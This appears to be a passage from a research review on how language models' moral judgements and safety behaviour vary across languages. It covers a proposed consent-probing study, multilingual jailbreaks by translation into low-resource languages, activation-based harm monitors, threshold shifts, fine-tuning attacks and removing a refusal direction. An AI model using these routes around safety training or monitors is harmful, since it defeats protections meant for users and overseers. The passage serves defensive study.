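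Li and colleagues controlled the language of the models' written reasoning but not the computation behind it. Some models also failed to reason in English about a Chinese dilemma when instructed to. Among the models that usually followed the instruction, reasoning language had 1.6 times as large an effect as input language on the Chinese collection, rather than twice as large. Reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, so part of the effect may come from the models reasoning less.

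The models were generally more lenient in Chinese, but the moral concerns that predicted their verdicts, such as care and loyalty, kept nearly the same order of importance (an average rank correlation of 0.88). Li and colleagues conclude that the language changes only how severely the models judge, not their priorities. In the models' representations, this would correspond to parallel directions with a shifted threshold, and recalibration might correct the difference in severity.

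Their results for individual dilemmas are less encouraging. On the Reddit set, changing the dilemma's language reversed about as many verdicts as changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese set, changing the dilemma's language reversed more verdicts in four of the nine models. Many of these reversals must have cancelled out in the averages. If 10% of verdicts change from guilty to innocent and 9% change the other way, the overall rate moves by only one point. No change of threshold would correct both kinds of reversal. Some reversals may come from rewording alone, so paraphrases would again be a useful baseline.

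Differences in a model's moral judgements between languages would be desirable if they matched differences between the people who speak them, but there is little sign that they do. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 open models of 2 to 70 billion parameters on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. The models agreed most with English speakers, scoring 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

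The score is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each possible verdict. If two verdicts are equally common, a model that always gives the same one scores 0.33. The Hindi result could therefore mean that the models often favoured one verdict rather than applied a different morality.

The models' explanations differed less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations were based mostly on consequences in every language except Hindi, where they put more emphasis on duty. Another language model classified the explanations, and a written explanation doesn't always reflect how a model reached its verdict. Still, the study is a reason not to treat similar explanations as proof of similar judgement.

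### Four scenarios for consent

The following design would test whether a model represents consent the same way in English and Spanish. Each story has four versions. All four begin by saying that Ana lends her car only to insured drivers and that Luis knows this, and all four end with "Luis drives away in Ana's car."

| Scenario | Is Luis insured? | What Luis tells Ana | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
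| Free agreement | Yes | "I'm insured. I'd be very grateful." | Yes |
| Agreement under pressure | Yes | "I'm insured. Say no and I'll reveal your secret." | Yes |
| Agreement without information | No | "I'm insured. I'd be very grateful." | Yes |
| Refusal | Yes | "I'm insured. I'd be very grateful." | No |

Each of the last three versions differs from free agreement in one respect. Ana is a sober adult in every version, so that differences in capacity don't affect the results. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2021) reports that people are less likely to accept consent as valid when someone lacks the capacity to decide autonomously. The third version uses a lie, as Sommers's stories do. Withholding a fact without lying may produce different judgements, so it should be a separate condition.

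A real test would need about 200 stories on different subjects, such as medical treatment, personal data and photographs. Writers in each language should write half of the stories, and translators should put each one into the other language. All versions of a story, in both languages, should be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

Even with such close matching, a probe could succeed by detecting only the threat, the lie or the word "no". Each cue needs a control in which it appears without affecting consent, or in which consent is missing without the cue.

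| Possible shortcut | Control story |
|---|---|
| Any threat means no consent | Luis writes the threat in a message that Ana never sees, and she agrees |
| Any lie means no consent | Luis lies about his insurance, but Ana doesn't mind lending to uninsured drivers |
| The word "no" means no consent | Ana says no when Luis asks if she needs the car today, then agrees to lend it |
| Any "yes" means consent | Ana agrees to lend her car, but Luis takes Marta's |
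| Any wrongdoing means no consent | Luis borrows the car with permission and drives dangerously |
| Good intentions mean consent | A neighbour moves the car without asking, to save it from a falling tree |

The last two controls are especially important because models seem to represent many kinds of moral judgement in overlapping ways. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares directions for six moral themes in a model with one billion parameters. The average cosine between them was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compares how neurons respond when an acceptable case becomes unacceptable. In the late layers, responses to moral cases correlated at 0.70 to 0.94 with responses to cases involving other kinds of norm.

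This overlap could make two unrelated representations of consent look the same. Suppose the difference between refusal and free agreement is (3, 1, 0) in English and (3, 0, 1) in Spanish, where the first number represents general wrongness. The cosine is 0.9. Removing the first number leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. A researcher can estimate a wrongness direction from stories that have nothing to do with consent, remove it from both differences, and report the cosine before and after. A high cosine after the removal is good evidence that the two languages share something beyond wrongness, but a low one is harder to interpret. The lack of consent is often what makes an act wrong, so removing wrongness may also remove part of the concept of consent.

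### Labels from native speakers

Speakers of each language should label the stories independently. Each person should read only one version of a story, so that comparing versions doesn't influence their answers. They should rate from 0 to 100 whether Ana consented, whether she was free to refuse, whether she knew what she needed to know, whether Luis was entitled to take the car, and how wrongly he acted.

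Asking several questions makes the test less dependent on a good translation of "consent". Respondents who read Sommers's stories about sex gave similar answers when the question asked whether the act was "freely chosen" or whether the person agreed "voluntarily". The corresponding Spanish words may not produce similar answers.

Ten ratings for each version of 200 stories give 8,000 sets of answers per language. If people disagree as much as they did about the bunion operation, the average for a single story will have a standard error of about 14 points. The averages for the four scenarios will be much more precise because each combines 2,000 ratings. The researcher should also keep the spread of the answers, because if half the speakers answer 0 and half answer 100, a model that outputs 50 has not reproduced anyone's judgement.

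### What to measure

Activations should come from the last token of the story, before any question, so that they can't depend on how the question translates "consent". The measurements are:

1. Separation within each language. Train a probe in English and another in Spanish to distinguish free agreement from each of the other scenarios, then test them on new stories and on the controls.
2. Directions. In each language, subtract the average for free agreement from the averages for pressure, missing information and refusal. Compare each of the three directions with its counterpart in the other language and with the other two, using a noise ceiling and shuffled labels.
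3. Transfer. Train an English probe on free agreement, pressure and refusal, then use it to score the Spanish stories about missing information, which contain a kind of failure that the probe has never seen.
4. Verdicts. Ask the model the same questions as the human raters, varying the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately.
5. Interventions. Add each language's refusal-of-consent direction, the one from the refusal scenario, while the model judges stories in the other language. Check whether its consent ratings change more than its wrongness ratings, and more than they do with a random direction of the same length.

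In the transfer test, the right result depends on the human ratings. If Spanish speakers rate deceived agreement close to free agreement, as Americans did in some of Sommers's stories, a probe that scores the two alike has not failed. The researcher should therefore check whether the probe's scores put the cases in the same order as the human ratings.

### What the results would mean

If the probes trained within a language fail on the control stories, the test can't show whether the languages share a representation of consent. The model may not follow the stories, or the information may be at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't use. If the probes succeed, the results could fall into several patterns:

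| Speakers' judgements | Directions across languages | Model's verdicts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Similar | Match both groups | The model has a shared representation and applies it as speakers do |
| Agree | Similar | Match in English only | The representation is shared, but the Spanish threshold or a later step differs |
| Agree | Different | Match both groups | The model reaches the same judgements in different ways, so an English monitor may fail in Spanish |
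| Differ | Similar | Match English speakers in both languages | The model applies an English boundary to Spanish |
| Differ | Similar | Match each group | The languages share the ingredients of consent, and the model draws the boundary locally |

Suppose English speakers give agreement obtained by deception an average consent rating of 70, Spanish speakers give it 35, and the model answers 70 in both languages. The model's directions for consent might be parallel across the two languages and its verdicts consistent, but it would still be wrong about what Spanish speakers count as consent.

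The human answers may also show that the two groups differ only in how they use the word. If they disagree about whether Ana "consented" but agree about whether she was free, whether she was informed and whether Luis was entitled to take the car, they probably share the moral judgement and attach the word to different parts of it. It is then fairest to compare the model's answers with theirs on Luis's entitlement, because that question doesn't depend on an exact Spanish equivalent of "consent".

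## What shared geometry means for defence and attack

If a model represents harm the same way in every language, safety training in English can also protect it in other languages, but damage to its safeguards in one language can spread to the others. Separate representations contain that damage, but a user may get around a refusal by translating the request.

| | One shared representation | Separate representations |
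|---|---|---|
| Safety training in English | Carries over to other languages | Developers have to repeat it in each language |
| Monitor trained on English | Works elsewhere, perhaps with a new threshold | Misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones |
| Damage to safety in one language | Weakens safety in the others | Stays mostly in that language |
| Translating a refused request | Gains little | May get an answer |

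Most models fall between the two columns, and the same language can be well protected in one model and badly protected in another.

### Weaker languages since 2023

In 2023, two groups demonstrated the weakness in the last row. Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded more often in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern and published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) cites the explanation that models learn from a much wider range of text than developers use for safety training, so their abilities extend further than their safeguards.

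Open models from 2024 still gave harmful answers more often in some languages than in English. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 4% of MultiJail prompts in English and 56% in Swahili. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark and got 7% in English and 31% in Swahili. Both papers used GPT-4o as the judge, so smaller details of the test can greatly change the figure for a language the model handles less well.

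Models also differ in which languages they are weak in. On another set of prompts, Bu and colleagues judged 94% of Gemma 2 9B's Swahili answers safe, but only 41% of its Pashto answers and 19% of its Kurdish ones.

### Low harm without refusal

Commercial models from 2025 had a gap too. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied agents, models that can use tools such as a web browser. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then refuse to help.

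On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages. This wasn't just a general increase in tool use, because the four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. Their rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo.

Multiplying the share of requests for which a model fetched the page by the share of those that got a harmful answer gives an overall rate:

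| Model | English | Chinese | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 29% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 45% | 46% | 62% |

Newer models have replaced all four. The rates are also specific to this test, in which every page directly assisted with the harmful task.

The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers in the four lower-resource languages than in English, mostly because they failed to do the task more often. Once they had fetched the page, 64% of their answers were harmful in English and 53% in the lower-resource languages. The share of answers that failed to do the task rose from 8% to 22%, while they refused about a quarter of the time in both cases.

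These models often hadn't understood the request. When Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise its goal, they succeeded for 99% of English requests and 10% to 48% of those in the lower-resource languages. When the models understood the request, they gave harmful answers about as often in the lower-resource languages (71%) as in English (68%), excluding requests for copyrighted text. The exact shares are uncertain because an automated judge sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and no person checked its labels.

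If a model fails to help with harmful requests only because it is bad at the language, that protection disappears as it learns the language. Poor language ability also makes safety scores hard to interpret, because a model that can't answer anything in Igbo gets a perfect safety score.

### One monitor for many languages

Verma and colleagues built OMNIGuard, a monitor that checks the activations of Llama 3.3 70B for harm. They first searched for a layer where sentences and their translations have similar activations. They scored each layer by taking the average cosine similarity between the activations of English sentences and those of their translations, then subtracting the average for sentences that aren't translations of each other. The subtraction is necessary because all activations at a layer can be similar, whatever the sentences mean.

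Layer 57 of 81 scored highest. A small neural network was trained to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from their activations at that layer, averaged over each prompt's tokens. On four collections of toxic and ordinary text, average accuracy was 73% at layer 57 and 59% at the last layer.

Verma and colleagues trained the monitor on 2,800 English prompts, translated into 28 other languages and eight encodings of English. They then tested it in 53 languages and 20 encodings. The strongest competitor was PolyGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.9 million examples in 17 languages.

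| Accuracy | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encoded English |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |

Across seven English collections in translation, OMNIGuard's accuracy was 84.9% overall and 81.9% in the languages and encodings missing from its training data.

These figures mostly measure how many harmful prompts a monitor catches, not how often it flags harmless ones. One classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing, and it scored close to 0% on five of the seven translated collections and about 50% on the other two. The five must therefore consist almost entirely of harmful prompts, and a monitor that flagged everything would score nearly 100% on them. On the two mixed collections, OMNIGuard scored 76.7% and 75.1%, slightly below PolyGuard's 78.3% and 76.5%.

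The results also don't show how well a monitor trained only on English would do. Many of the unseen languages have close relatives in the training set, such as Bosnian for Croatian and Serbian, or Swedish for Danish and Norwegian.

OMNIGuard works best if translations have nearly the same activation at one layer. This is stricter than requiring parallel directions, because OMNIGuard's network receives each activation with its language offset included. Training on many languages relaxes the requirement, since the network can learn where each language's harmful prompts lie. If two languages' activations match only after a rotation, a developer could apply that rotation before using the monitor, much as RoSh does for factual claims.

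The model also has to understand the language. OMNIGuard was generally more accurate in languages where Llama was better at judging sentiment. Using this kind of monitor requires access to the model's activations, but it adds little computation because the model computes them anyway. In a speed test, OMNIGuard took 0.04 seconds and the fastest separate monitor took 4.85 seconds.

### A 1% false-alarm rate in another language

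Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless English requests average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful ones average 4 with the same spread. If both are normally distributed, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless requests and catches 95% of harmful ones. In another language, the offset may move every score up or down by the same amount:

| Shift in scores | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught |
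|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 75% |
| 0 (English) | 1% | 95% |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 98% |
| +1 | 9.2% | 99.6% |
| +2 | 37% | over 99.9% |

The AUROC within each language stays at 0.998.

This greatly affects the people who review alerts, because most requests are harmless. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the English monitor raises 999 false alarms and catches 95 harmful requests, so about one alert in 12 is real. In a language with a shift of +1, it raises about 9,200 false alarms and catches nearly all 100 harmful requests, so about one alert in 90 is real. Reviewers may start ignoring alerts in that language, and if the monitor blocks requests automatically, people who speak the language lose access to ordinary help.

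Existing classifiers have uneven false-alarm rates across languages. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) used the classifier Qwen3Guard to check the text of answers from Tiny Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. It flagged 1.6% of answers to harmless prompts in English, 4.8% in Chinese, 5.6% in Korean and 10.4% in Swahili. If the classifier's scores were normally distributed with equal spread in each language, a shift of 0.9 standard deviations would be enough to explain the gap between English and Swahili. However, some of the flagged answers may have been harmful, and Qwen3Guard agreed less well with human labels in Swahili than in the other three languages.

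The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each language, but the one or two labelled examples that often helped Aziz and colleagues are too few to set a false-alarm rate of 1%. A threshold with that rate would flag about 10 of every 1,000 harmless requests, give or take 3, so a developer needs at least 1,000 harmless requests to check it. These are easier to collect than dangerous ones, and they should include some that closely resemble harmful requests (hard negatives).

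### Training for the same behaviour in every language

Bu and colleagues train the model itself so that translations of a prompt have similar activations. They take the activation of each prompt in ten languages, pass it through a learned linear map and scale the result to length one. They then put the ten vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values. If all ten vectors are the same, only the largest singular value, σ₁, is above zero. The training penalises the model by

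−log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply the penalty distinguishes large singular values from small ones. With just two languages whose vectors have a cosine of *c*, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). If τ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.69 when *c* is 0, 0.07 when *c* is 0.5, and less than 0.001 when *c* is 1.

They add this penalty to ordinary safety training, in which the model learns to prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one for each of 2,835 English prompts. The other nine languages need translated prompts but no translated answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the shares of answers judged safe were:

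| Training | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 93% | 96% | 53% | 6% | 12% | 60% |
| English safety training | 99% | 98% | 71% | 7% | 17% | 66% |
| With consistency penalty | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% | 96% |

English safety training alone did little for the weakest languages, and it carried over less in larger models. The average rose by 16 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, 10 points in the 3-billion one and 7 points in the 7-billion one. These are only three sizes of one model family, but the results are a reason not to assume that safety training will carry over between languages by default in larger models.

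The gain from the consistency penalty is probably smaller than it looks. The judge graded helpfulness along with safety, so some garbled Swahili answers may have counted as unsafe before training. After training, some answers seem to be safe because the model failed to process the question. In one published example, it replies in English that the question "seems to be in Swahili" and asks the user to rephrase it. Bu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't test harmless requests, so we can't tell how often the trained model fails to answer ordinary questions in Kurdish.

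Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 55% to 53% in Qwen and rose from 49% to 55% in Gemma, but the test doesn't cover Kurdish or Pashto. When Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the translated training sentences, Qwen's safety score stayed at 97% while its knowledge score fell to 46%. The safety score evidently depends much less than the knowledge score on how accurately the model understands each prompt.

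Yang and colleagues use similarities between languages that already exist in the model. They use the silhouette score to find the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning rather than by language. In the seven models they examined, this layer was 44% to 68% of the way through. They train a small network to recognise harmful requests from the activations at that layer, using only English, Chinese and Korean. Then they train the model to take the network's output into account when it answers.

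The table compares their method, LASA, with ordinary safety training in the same three languages. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two benchmarks. "All" is the average across ten languages.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, all | Llama, Swahili | Qwen 2.5 7B, all | Qwen, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24.7% | 52% | 18.8% | 71% |
| Ordinary safety training (KTO) | 4.4% | 22% | 10.7% | 65% |
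| LASA | 2.8% | 12% | 4.1% | 19% |

In Llama, ordinary training carried over well and LASA added a little. In Qwen, ordinary training hardly helped in Swahili, so LASA made a much bigger difference there.

LASA depends on finding a layer where the languages already match. When the small network read Llama's last layer, 8.0% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 2.8% at the best layer. The network also recognised harmful Swahili requests better in models that scored higher on a Swahili knowledge test. LASA works best on harm that is stated openly. When the model had to infer the harmful meaning, 11% of requests succeeded with LASA and 4% with one of the ordinary training methods.

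Bu and colleagues applied their penalty at the last layer, where LASA did poorly. The two results are compatible because the penalty creates a match between languages, while LASA relies on a match that already exists. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) finds that safety-related signals are spread over several layers, which is a reason for caution about both methods.

### Damage that carries over

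Training can also weaken safety in many languages at once. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that harmful fine-tuning (further training on harmful examples) in one language weakened safety in all the languages they tested. The models could still answer ordinary questions in those languages.

Harmless fine-tuning, which many businesses use to adapt a model to their needs, can weaken safety too, but much less uniformly. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the same harmless material in nine languages. One model complied with four times as many harmful requests in the language it was fine-tuned in, but generally complied with fewer in English. The smallest model mostly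 complied with fewer in both, possibly because its answers had become worse overall.

Nikkumbh and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a model less safe in a language missing from the fine-tuning data. They first fine-tuned Tiny Aya on harmless English, Korean and Chinese instructions. Qwen3Guard then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%, with no detectable change in English. When they fine-tuned on only English and Chinese, the Korean figure still rose to about 18%.

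Part of this rise comes from the classifier, which also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts after fine-tuning. Three native Korean speakers judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. They also found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was only 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's.

In Swahili, by contrast, refusals of harmful prompts fell by 9 points, but the share of flagged answers hardly changed. The model's Swahili may be too poor for its answers to do much harm when it fails to refuse, or the classifier may miss harmful answers in Swahili. Either way, a developer who checked only the share of flagged answers would have missed the drop in refusals.

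Adding a few dozen of the model's own earlier refusals to the training data reduced the damage in Korean, but the model then refused more harmless requests. Neither fine-tuning study compared harmfulness directions between languages before and after training, so they show that damage can spread from one language to another, but not that it spreads through a shared direction.

### Who can exploit it, and whether sharing is a net gain

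Only someone who can change a model's activations or weights can exploit shared geometry directly. Anyone who downloads an openly released model could disable refusal in many languages at once, as Wang and colleagues did by removing a single direction. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't do this, but customers allowed to fine-tune it can change its behaviour, though they can't inspect its activations. The company hosting the model can screen their training data and test the result, preferably in languages that data didn't include.

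An ordinary user can try to get around a model's refusals by translating a request, which works best when safety is not shared across languages. Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests in each of ten languages. If the failures are independent, someone who tries all ten languages gets an answer to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmful requests. If the model fails on the same requests in every language, they still get an answer to only 5%. More sharing therefore makes a hosted model safer even if its average refusal rate doesn't change.

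If anyone can download a model, separate representations for each language offer little protection against deliberate misuse. A person who has disabled refusal in English can translate a request into English and translate the answer back. Shared representations save them the translation, which is a small advantage now that machine translation is cheap.

The more serious risks of shared geometry are accidental. A well-meaning developer can weaken safety in languages they never test, and a type of harm that English-speaking annotators overlook will be missing from every language's safeguards. Testing in many languages addresses the first problem, but the second requires people who speak those languages to write some of the safety examples.

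Consistency is also not always desirable. Bu and colleagues define it as taking the same stance in every language, on values as well as safety. That goal suits requests for help building a bomb, but if English and Spanish speakers disagree about whether a lie invalidates consent, the training would push the model towards one group's answer in both languages. A developer can avoid this by applying the consistency penalty only to requests that speakers of all the languages agree are harmful.
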